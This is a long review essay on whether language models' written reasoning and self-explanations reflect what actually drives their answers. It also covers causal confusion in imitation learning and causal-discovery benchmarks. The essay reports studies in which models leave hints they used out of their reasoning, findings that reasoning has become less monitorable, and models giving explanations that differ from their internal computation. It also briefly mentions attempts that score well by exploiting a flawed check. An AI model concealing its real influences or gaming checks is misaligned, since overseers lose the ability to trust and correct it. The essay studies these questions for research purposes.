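GPT-4 made mistakes in the steps of about three quarters of its additions, yet nearly all its totals were correct. It can add six-digit numbers without writing out any steps, so it could get the total right even when a written step used the wrong digits. In multiplication, it sometimes got every partial product right but then failed to collect them or add them up. GPT-3.5 did this in 44% of cases.

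The written steps affected GPT-4's answers on exactly the three tasks where reasoning improved its score. GPT-3.5 did not follow this pattern. Its steps affected its answers in multiplication and on LogiQA but lowered its accuracy on both, so a chain of thought can affect answers without improving them.

These classifications are rougher than they look in the graphs. Bao and colleagues reworded the instructions but never changed the question, so a model that answered straight from the question would look isolated. GPT-4 may have done this on the two logic tests, in which case the question was a common cause of the reasoning and the answer. The classifications also depend on test size. A wrong suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO and 1.7 points on ProofWriter, but Bao and colleagues treat only the ProofWriter drop as an effect, because that test had about three times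 as many questions. Finally, a worked solution to a word problem ends with the answer, so a model could score 100% by copying the last line.

Training can make a model's answer depend less on its written reasoning steps. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, altering the steps changed accuracy by an average of 20 points in the base model, 18 points after fine-tuning on instructions, and 14 points after training on human preferences.

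### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether that reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option (A). When the hint changed the answer, they judged the reasoning faithful only if it mentioned the hint.

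Models usually didn't disclose in their written reasoning that they had used a hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the disclosure rate as 1% to 20%, while *Lie to Me* (2026) gives Chen, Benton and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1 as 39%. The lower range probably describes particular kinds of hint, and the higher figure is probably an average.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint is not the same as reasoning unfaithfully, because nobody should expect a short narrative to contain everything a network computed. The objection is right that the tests show only an omission. A model might read the professor's opinion, write ordinary arguments for option (A), and choose (A) because of those arguments. Its written reasoning would be incomplete but would still cause the answer. But the omitted hint is the important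 part for someone who wants to know whether the model favoured the professor's view.

Results from 2026 vary so much that no single disclosure rate means much:

- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models, whose scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. How developers had trained a model predicted its score better than its size did.
- *Lie to Me* found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model.
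- *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final reply, and in 11.8% it did so in neither.
- *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible hints 35.3% of the time and extreme ones 5.1% of the time.

Users often see only the final reply, so models would seem less open to them than to researchers who read the reasoning. Training for reasoning may also make models more open. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on questions with the Stanford professor hint, compared with 43.9% for the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B. The score combines faithfulness with how fully the model spells out its reasoning, so it is not just the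 share of cases in which the model mentioned the professor.

There is less public evidence about the newest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that the reasoning had become less useful for detecting what the model is doing.

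### Irrelevant steps that improve accuracy

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning steps help only if they are relevant. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In one training set, each solution came after a correct trace, which is a record of a standard search algorithm exploring that maze. In another, they shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze.

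| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Traces of other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching corridors | Same kind | 80% | 83% |
| Branching corridors | Caves | 0% | 12% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56% | 89% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | 62% | 95% |

A network trained on corridor mazes without traces solved only 10% of them. Training on irrelevant traces therefore helped a lot, usually more than training on correct ones. The networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

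Even after training on correct traces, the networks sometimes wrote an invalid search and then the right path. Among correct answers, the share with a valid trace fell from 93% on the easiest corridor mazes to 52% on the hardest. Trace length alone would probably not cause such a large drop, although harder mazes need longer traces and one false step makes a trace invalid. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the network trained on randomly placed walls from 56% to 89% on mazes of the same kind, but lowered its share of valid traces from 81% to 43%.

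Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the steps' meaning to a human reader is not the main reason they help. Their results support this for mazes, and they report broadly similar results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. But comparing training sets doesn't show which graph describes the trained network. Shuffled traces might have taught it general facts about grids, or given it extra tokens to use for computation that no reader would recognise. Editing a trace just before the network answers would show whether the answer depends on it.

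*State over Tokens* (2025) calls the sequence "reasoning tokens" when it carries the state of a computation from one step to the next, and "reasoning text" when someone reads it as English. An irrelevant search makes no sense as text but could still help the model compute the answer. In other tasks the content clearly matters, though the prose around it may not. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from worked multiplications, with little effect on performance. Performance depended on the intermediate results.

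### Tasks that need written steps

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to pass intermediate results through the tokens it writes, so those results must affect the answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this idea to re-examine the hint experiments.

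METR first corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Researchers had assumed that a model used the hint if it got a question wrong without one and right with one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 16 of 52 previously missed questions right when METR gave it a second attempt without a hint, so some apparent cases of concealment were probably guesses. Anthropic's later work adjusted for random guessing, but not for a model that guesses after ruling out some of the options.

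METR therefore used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed ten times. It also made many of the clues harder. In one, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. The email says that the answer to the maths problem is 4 more than the pasta's original length. A model that can't work this out immediately has to write down something like 8 + 3 = 11 and 11 + 4 = 15.

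METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with clues that the models could not use without writing. In 21,272 runs, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A model passed if it did either, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's. For example, if the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, a model that falsely claims a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then adds 7 still passes, because it shows the calculation. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed, even on complex clues.

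METR found that the reasoning steps were readable. The limit on computation per token explains why the steps had to carry information, but not why people could read it. Another model, OpenAI's o3, could also use the reasoning to detect 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, while wrongly flagging 3.8% of solutions that hadn't used one. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention, so even unfaithful reasoning contained evidence of how the model had reached its answer.

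METR acknowledges that its setup was artificial. It told the models to use the clues, and it excluded clues that they seldom used. It also could not rule out that stronger methods than prompting would make models hide their steps. More capable models will solve more problems without writing out steps, as GPT-4 did with addition, but people also give them harder problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt that May. A model seems unlikely to reach a long new argument without using the steps it writes.

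Writing out reasoning steps may not improve a judgement that doesn't need them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources of information. The models gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first. The flaw was present before the reasoning began. Such a model could reason carefully about a drug trial and still base its conclusion on figures that cannot be true.

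### Causal structure behind the text

A model can represent causal structure and still write reasoning that plays no part in producing its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal variable for Texas to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, without writing "Texas". A model might similarly use a variable for air pressure to answer correctly that holding up a barometer's needle won't prevent the storm, then write an explanation about wind. Its answer would come from a causal model even though its explanation was unfaithful.

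Even when written reasoning causes a right answer, it is also weak evidence that the model has learned causal structure. The large gains from reasoning on CLadder's counterfactual questions suggest that the written steps help produce the answers there. But a model might write that air pressure drives both the barometer needle and the storm because philosophers have written it so often, and then base its answer on that sentence. The steps would cause the answer, yet the model might fail on an instrument that nobody had discussed.

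Wang and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought reasoning is correlational because a model chooses each step by its probability given the question and the earlier steps. Every language model that generates text token by token does this, including one that has learned the barometer's mechanism and gives the correct next step the highest probability. We therefore can't use this fact to determine whether the probabilities come from a mechanism or from familiar phrases.

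Editing the steps could provide a better test if researchers checked whether the answer changed correctly, not just whether it changed. Suppose a model is reasoning about whether the prisoner in Pearl's firing squad example would have lived if rifleman A had not fired. Inserting "B's rifle had jammed" into its reasoning should change the answer from no to yes, while inserting "B was left-handed" should leave it the same. A model that responded correctly to many such edits, in systems with invented events, would be using its written steps as a causal model.

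## Whether models can explain the causes of their own behaviour

A model can also explain an answer after giving it. Such an explanation is a causal claim about the network, so researchers can check it by tracing and changing the network's activations. This is easier than checking most causal claims about drugs or economies.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced the features that led to this answer and found two pathways working in parallel:

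1. The approximate pathway uses the rough size of the numbers. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The last-digit pathway ignores size. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

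The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses it in other contexts too. One was a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, in which the tens digit depends on the carry. In the pathways the researchers traced, however, the tens digit comes from the rough size of the sum, with no carry. They found the same features when they traced the answer in the longer conversation, so Claude had not switched to the school method there.

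A further swap, replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for two numbers ending in 1, would distinguish the two accounts. Under the school method, the last digit would become 2 with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 82. Under the parallel method, the answer would be the closest number to 92 that ends in 2, which is 92 itself. The team found that suppressing the last-digit features left the approximate pathway mostly intact, which makes 92 the more likely answer.

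Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were right, but it learned to explain by imitating people's explanations. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the features. This makes the example an unusually clear case of learned causal language. "Carried the 1" names a cause, fits the answer and describes how many people add, but not what happened in the network. The explanation is partly right, because the model does look up 6 and 9. The tracing method also captures only part of the computation, so a carry might exist in the rest.

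We can infer little from the mistake about how well Claude understands the school method. If a child answered 85, Claude could probably work out that the child had forgotten to carry. Its causal model of carrying may be good, but it applied that model to the wrong system.

### Plausible causes

People also make mistakes when explaining their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but did not mention position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general theories about what usually influences such choices.

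The shoppers were not bad at reasoning about causes. Quality often does explain why somebody prefers one pair of stockings to another, and a shopper who wrongly cited it could still have diagnosed a broken washing machine. Similarly, a model that explains its own behaviour poorly may still have learned the causal structure of the rest of the world.

Accurate self-explanations are also ambiguous, because a model can often produce them from general knowledge of why such choices are made. If a model says that it recommended a flat because of the low rent, the statement may be true, but anybody could have guessed it. A correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if an outsider with the same general knowledge would have been less accurate.

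*Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks ordinary explanations by comparing the concepts they mention with the concepts that actually affect the answers. For example, a question might describe a young man and an old man and ask which one forgot an appointment. If swapping their ages changes the model's answer, but its explanation mentions only how each man behaved, the explanation has left out a cause. The study tested three models on two sets of questions and found some explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and others that misstated which evidence had affected medical answers. Unlike tests that plant a hint, this method can uncover influences the researchers did not introduce.

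### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, directly compared models with outsiders. They asked a model questions about what it would write, such as what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

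Models were initially no better at this than a program that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 49%.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 49% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 32%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 37%. Since each model was better at predicting itself, greater general ability can't explain the advantage. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

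Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data contained no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

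These results are good evidence that the models were not just reciting facts about themselves. But Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism, self-simulation, that involves no knowledge of causes. The model first computes the word it would have written, then finds the second letter. Similarly, a person can learn what a calculator will display by pressing the keys, without knowing how its circuits work. Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since a long story is hard to compute in one step.

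Binder and colleagues came closer to asking about causes when they tested whether models could predict if a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted whether its own answer would change with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's changes with 76.5% accuracy. The advantage models had in predicting their own behaviour disappeared when the question was about what influences that behaviour.

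*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model does because the two models differ, and not because it can introspect. This is plausible because each question contains the original prompt, so a Llama model reading it will tend to compute a typical Llama completion. Comparing the model with a close relative would be a stricter control than comparing it with a model from another company.

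### Reporting what drives a choice

A model that can predict its own choices may not be able to report what causes them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, which specified how changing that attribute would affect the choice. If ceiling height had a weight of −80, raising a flat's ceiling would make Macbeth less likely to choose it.

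The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without stating the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices by the models to work out the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each agent and report the weights, so the models couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices.

The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that drove the models' choices. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and guessing would give 0.

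| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences that fine-tuning had not taught, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The low scores in the first row show that common sense was not enough to guess the random weights. The reports are still far from precise, since a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. People are not perfect at this either, and Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in studies of people at about 0.80.

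Plunkett and colleagues say that they don't know whether the models introspected. Training the models on choices may also have taught them to describe those choices without inspecting the process that produced them. Someone who had read 50 of Macbeth's choices between flats could describe his taste too, but would be using knowledge of Macbeth rather than self-knowledge. To test whether the models introspect, researchers could train another model on the first model's choices and see whether it reports equally well how much weight each attribute carried.

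The last two rows are harder to interpret because their preferences were not random. The models chose on behalf of new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean. Common sense about what each character would like could have produced both the choices and the reports, so the two might agree without any self-knowledge. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

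The models were still doing more than reciting, because the random weights were never stated in the training data. They used thousands of examples to form general statements about which changes would matter, and those statements were right more often than chance. This is a modest form of learning causal structure from observed choices, whether or not it counts as introspection.

### Training models on the results of interventions

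Ordinary training never compares a model's explanations with its internal workings, but researchers can add that comparison. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They intervened on a model to find out what caused its outputs, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the results of those interventions.

In one task, the model reads "Paris is the capital of" and would normally continue with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with activations from "Rome is the capital of". A copy of the model then has to predict whether the output changes, and if so to what. Knowing that Rome is in Italy is not enough to answer correctly, because the result depends on which layers and token the researchers choose.

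In another task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The copy has to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. The hint affected the answer to about half the questions.

The table shows how often three explainers got the whole prediction right for one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
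|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 9% of cases. Models in studies of chain of thought also failed to mention hints, but here the researchers asked about the hint directly, so Qwen had not simply left it out of a short account. Training largely fixed the problem and made Qwen clearly better than Llama at answering a question about what influences Qwen. Binder and colleagues had found no such advantage with "Are you sure?", so their result does not hold for every kind of influence.

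A further task suggests that the advantage comes from similarity to the model being explained. The researchers gave several models features from inside Llama-3.1-8B and asked them to describe what activates each feature. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. Another language model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. But two close relatives of the Llama model, an earlier version and one tuned to follow instructions, both scored 77.

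The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and those of the smaller model. Li and colleagues conclude that models with more similar activations are more likely to succeed. What they call "privileged access" may therefore be more like an ability to interpret activations that resemble a model's own. A sibling model has this ability too, so it does not require a model to observe itself.

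Another reason not to read these results as self-observation is that the fine-tuned copy explains the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and fine-tuning may have changed how the copy works. For the tasks on features and replaced activations, the researchers also give the copy the relevant activations as part of its input. This is closer to interpreting a scan of one's own brain than to noticing a thought. The explanations could still be very useful, because a copy that correctly predicts the results of new interventions has learned something about the original's causal structure.

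### Noticing an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can detect a change in its own activations without being shown them. He recorded the activations that represent a known concept, such as loudness, then added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

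The strongest model in *Emergent Introspective Awareness* detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, but it could not have inferred the answer from its input, because the text in the conversation contained no clue. Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding activations for "volcano" makes a model more likely to write "volcano" in any sentence. It is stronger evidence that the model first reports something unusual, since the concept of a volcano gives it no particular reason to do so.

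A model inclined to claim unusual thoughts would pass some trials even if it detected nothing, so the test needs a control in which nobody adds anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues ran this control and found no false alarms, while detection rates were moderate across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant character, which developers train after the initial training on text. The researchers conclude that this later training largely brings out the ability. This makes it less likely that the models are just continuing the sort of text in which people describe strange thoughts.

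Large open models can also detect that something has changed without identifying what it is. When they guess, they tend to name common, concrete things such as an apple, giving a plausible answer much as the shoppers did.

Lindsey also tested whether a model can distinguish words it intended to write from words inserted into its reply. He started the reply with a word that did not fit, then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he had also added the concept for that word to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on how well the word fitted the text. In this narrow case, the model used some of the right evidence to explain its own behaviour, although Lindsey had planted that evidence.

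Training can make models better at detecting injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a trained DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters correctly identified an injected thought about a volcano, a concept not included in that training. However, none of these experiments involved asking a model why it gave an answer, and a model could detect an internal state and still be wrong about what caused it.

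### Which representations a model can put into words

The experiments so far do not show why a model can report some of its internal states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, proposes that a model can report only a small part of its processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which a limited workspace makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic.

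To find this part, the researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how each activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. For instance, an activation might make the word "Texas" more likely later in a conversation, even if the model is not about to write it. The lens would then identify Texas as a concept that the model is ready to express. The researchers call the set of all such representations the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the human workspace, say that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers.

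The lens selects representations by their effect on what the model writes, so the model's ability to report the contents of the J-space is unsurprising. The more informative finding is that the model can also call up these representations on request, use them as intermediate steps in silent reasoning, and pass them to many different later computations. If this is right, some of a model's reports about itself draw on the representations it reasons with.

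In the addition example, the theory suggests that the feature for a sum near 92 may lie outside the J-space, so Claude can use it to add but cannot report it. Or Claude may be able to report it but give the school explanation because that is what people write. Li and colleagues' method could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train a copy of the model on the results of interventions on many sums, then ask it what 36 + 59 would give if the feature for 6 and 9 were replaced with one for two numbers ending in 1. A copy that still relied on the school method would answer 82. If it answered 92, and correctly predicted the results of other swaps it had not seen, it would have learned how the original model really adds.

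## Models that act and experiment

A model that only reads depends on other people to have run the right experiments and reported them honestly, but a model that can act can run its own. For example, it can move a barometer's needle and see whether the weather changes. This counts as an intervention as long as nothing that affects the weather also affects when the model moves the needle. Acting also exposes causal errors, because a model that mistakes a sign for a cause will eventually try to change the outcome by changing the sign, and fail.

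### Braking because the brake light is on

Developers often begin training an agent by imitation. In behaviour cloning, they train a network to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation, then let it act on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose a network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but the network can predict the driver's recorded actions well by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts to brake. This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on a correlate of the outcome instead of its cause, and so makes mistakes when the two don't occur together.

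An invented example shows why the problem is hard to see in the recordings. Suppose an obstacle is in view for ten frames and absent for the next ten, the driver brakes only while it is in view, and the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. Copying the light then gives the right answer in 18 of every 20 frames, but one of the two errors comes when the obstacle appears and the car needs to brake.

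Covering the dashboard removes information but makes the network a better driver. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in several control tasks and Atari games when they added the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted new recordings better but earned lower rewards when it played. They also cite another team's driving simulation, in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

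To correct the mistake, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then used a few trials to find out which subset worked. In some versions they compared the rewards the network earned with different subsets. In others they asked the expert what to do in situations where the network's action depended on which subset it used. Both methods supply interventions, which the recordings lacked.

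### Whether scale cures causal confusion

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, claim that larger networks and more data reduce the problem. They trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games, using more than 8,300 hours of human play. The networks receive their own past key presses as well as the screen, so they can end up just repeating the last key. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

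They began with a toy version of the brake light. The input states whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake was on in the previous step, and adds three random numbers. Their measure is

log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

which is large for a network that brakes for obstacles and not for the light. All the nonlinear networks learned to do roughly this, and deeper ones learned it sooner. A linear network made no progress, although a correct linear solution exists. That is odd, because such a network amounts to logistic regression, which the same training procedure can normally solve. The toy result may therefore depend on the particular settings.

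The toy data also contain enough information to identify the obstacle, rather than the light, as the reason for braking. The expert brakes whenever there is an obstacle and never otherwise, while the light fails to match the braking each time an obstacle appears or disappears. A network has to use the obstacle to fit the recordings perfectly, and extra depth helps it fit them. If the light had matched the braking in every frame, nothing in the recordings would have favoured the obstacle, whatever the network's size.

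For the real games, the researchers replaced about half of the video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the record of key presses unchanged. Their "causality score" is the resulting change in the network's predictions. This score generally rose with the size of the network and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset.

The score measures how much a network relies on the screen, but not whether it relies on the right part. A network that braked for a dashboard light would score well, because the light is in the picture. The score also kept rising after networks had begun to overfit, fitting the training recordings at the expense of new ones. So Yue and colleagues have good evidence that scale makes networks rely more on the screen, which should reduce copying, but less evidence that it improves causal reasoning in general.

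### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An imitator can also go wrong by treating its own actions as if the expert had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A network trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, without learning how the expert knew.

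When the expert opens box 1, the network correctly predicts a prize. Now the network has to choose. The expert opened each box half the time, so the network picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probabilities are

- P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1
- P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. The location of the prize caused the expert's choice but not the network's, so the network's choice is no more evidence about the location than a needle pushed by hand is evidence about air pressure. The network should instead update its beliefs only on what it finds in the box:

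P(location | do(choice), result) ∝ P(location) × P(result | location, choice)

This calculation requires the causal structure. If opening a box put the prize in it, choosing box 1 would determine where the prize was.

Language models risk the same mistake because they learn from writers who knew more than they wrote down. Someone who writes that a minor composer died in 1783 has usually looked it up. A model that guesses 1783, and then trusts its own sentence as it would trust that writer's, will continue as though the date were established. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that keeps bringing up cheeseburgers even though the customer has said that tacos are on the menu. The problem disappears when the prompt contains everything the writer knew, because the writer's choice of words then gives no further information.

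### What reinforcement learning adds

Standard reinforcement learning avoids self-delusion because it treats an action as chosen from outside the system rather than as evidence about that system. Reinforcement learning is also now a large part of how developers train language models. OpenAI lists it among the foundations of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

In a typical programming exercise, the model receives a faulty program, reads some files, changes a few lines, runs the program and reads the result. It may repeat this many times before an automatic check scores the outcome.

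This gives the model the results of its own changes, including dull failures that people seldom write up. Developers can also reset a software environment to exactly the same starting state, which they can't do with a patient. Comparing two attempts that differ in one edit therefore comes close to answering a counterfactual question about that edit.

The score itself contains much less causal information. It shows that an attempt worked but not which of its 30 steps mattered, and an attempt can score well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the check. The training data also cover only actions the model tried, in environments that are easy and safe to reset, which favours software and games over medicine and economic policy.

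Such training could still teach models a general method of investigation, just as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned one from an expert's experiments. If it does, models should be able to figure out how unfamiliar systems work.

### Two special objects out of four

The blicket detector is a small test of this ability, in which the puzzle is to work out which objects make a machine light up. Under an OR rule, any one of the right objects is enough, while under an AND rule, all of them must be present. Google's LaMDA did badly on written versions of the task, and *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) suggested that such learning may require exploration rather than coming from language alone.

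In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own tests. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the models reliably inferred OR rules but failed on AND rules, a bias that adults share. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues then compared six models with people in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026). They used four objects and called the two that worked the machine "nexioms" to discourage players from relying on what they knew about blickets. The 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules make 32 hypotheses.

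A player can solve every OR case in this experiment by testing each of the four objects alone. Under the AND rule, none of those tests turns on the light. A better method there is to put all four objects on the machine and then leave out one at a time. The light goes off only when a nexiom is missing, so five tests are enough.

The table shows how often players identified both the objects and the rule. The last column gives the average number of tests in successful attempts.

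| Player | AND rule | OR rule | Tests used, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models lag behind the top human explorers, but they define these as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5, which was already about a year old, did better than the average adult and used slightly fewer tests. The difficulty with AND rules is therefore a limitation of particular models, not of language models in general. GPT-5 had probably read about blicket experiments, but it could not have learned from any text which of the four objects activated this machine.

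Some human participants only watched tests that another participant had chosen, so both had the same evidence. Under the AND rule, the watchers identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who chose the tests. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people learn best when each result answers a question they have just asked.

### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of problems much more complex than a machine with four objects and no randomness, such as finding out why a greenhouse's yield has dropped. In its main part, an agent reads a report on a failing production system with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. It can run 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and write code to analyse the results. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause.

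A hidden SCM generates all the data. The controls have realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so prior knowledge about greenhouses doesn't reveal which control matters. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best known fix.

The table gives the share of systems that three leading models fixed, for six of the nine kinds of problem.

| What makes the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
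|---|---|---|---|
| One control raises the reported output but not the true output | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only a middle dose works | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

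The figures for the two GPT models come from 18 attempts at each kind of problem, so 6% is a single success.

Overall, GPT-6 Astra fixed 53% of systems. A short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed 51%. Agents can therefore fix many of these systems by trying whatever correlates with success, without working out much of the structure. However, the script had the advantage of keeping all its data, while each agent had to use its own notes and code to recover earlier results.

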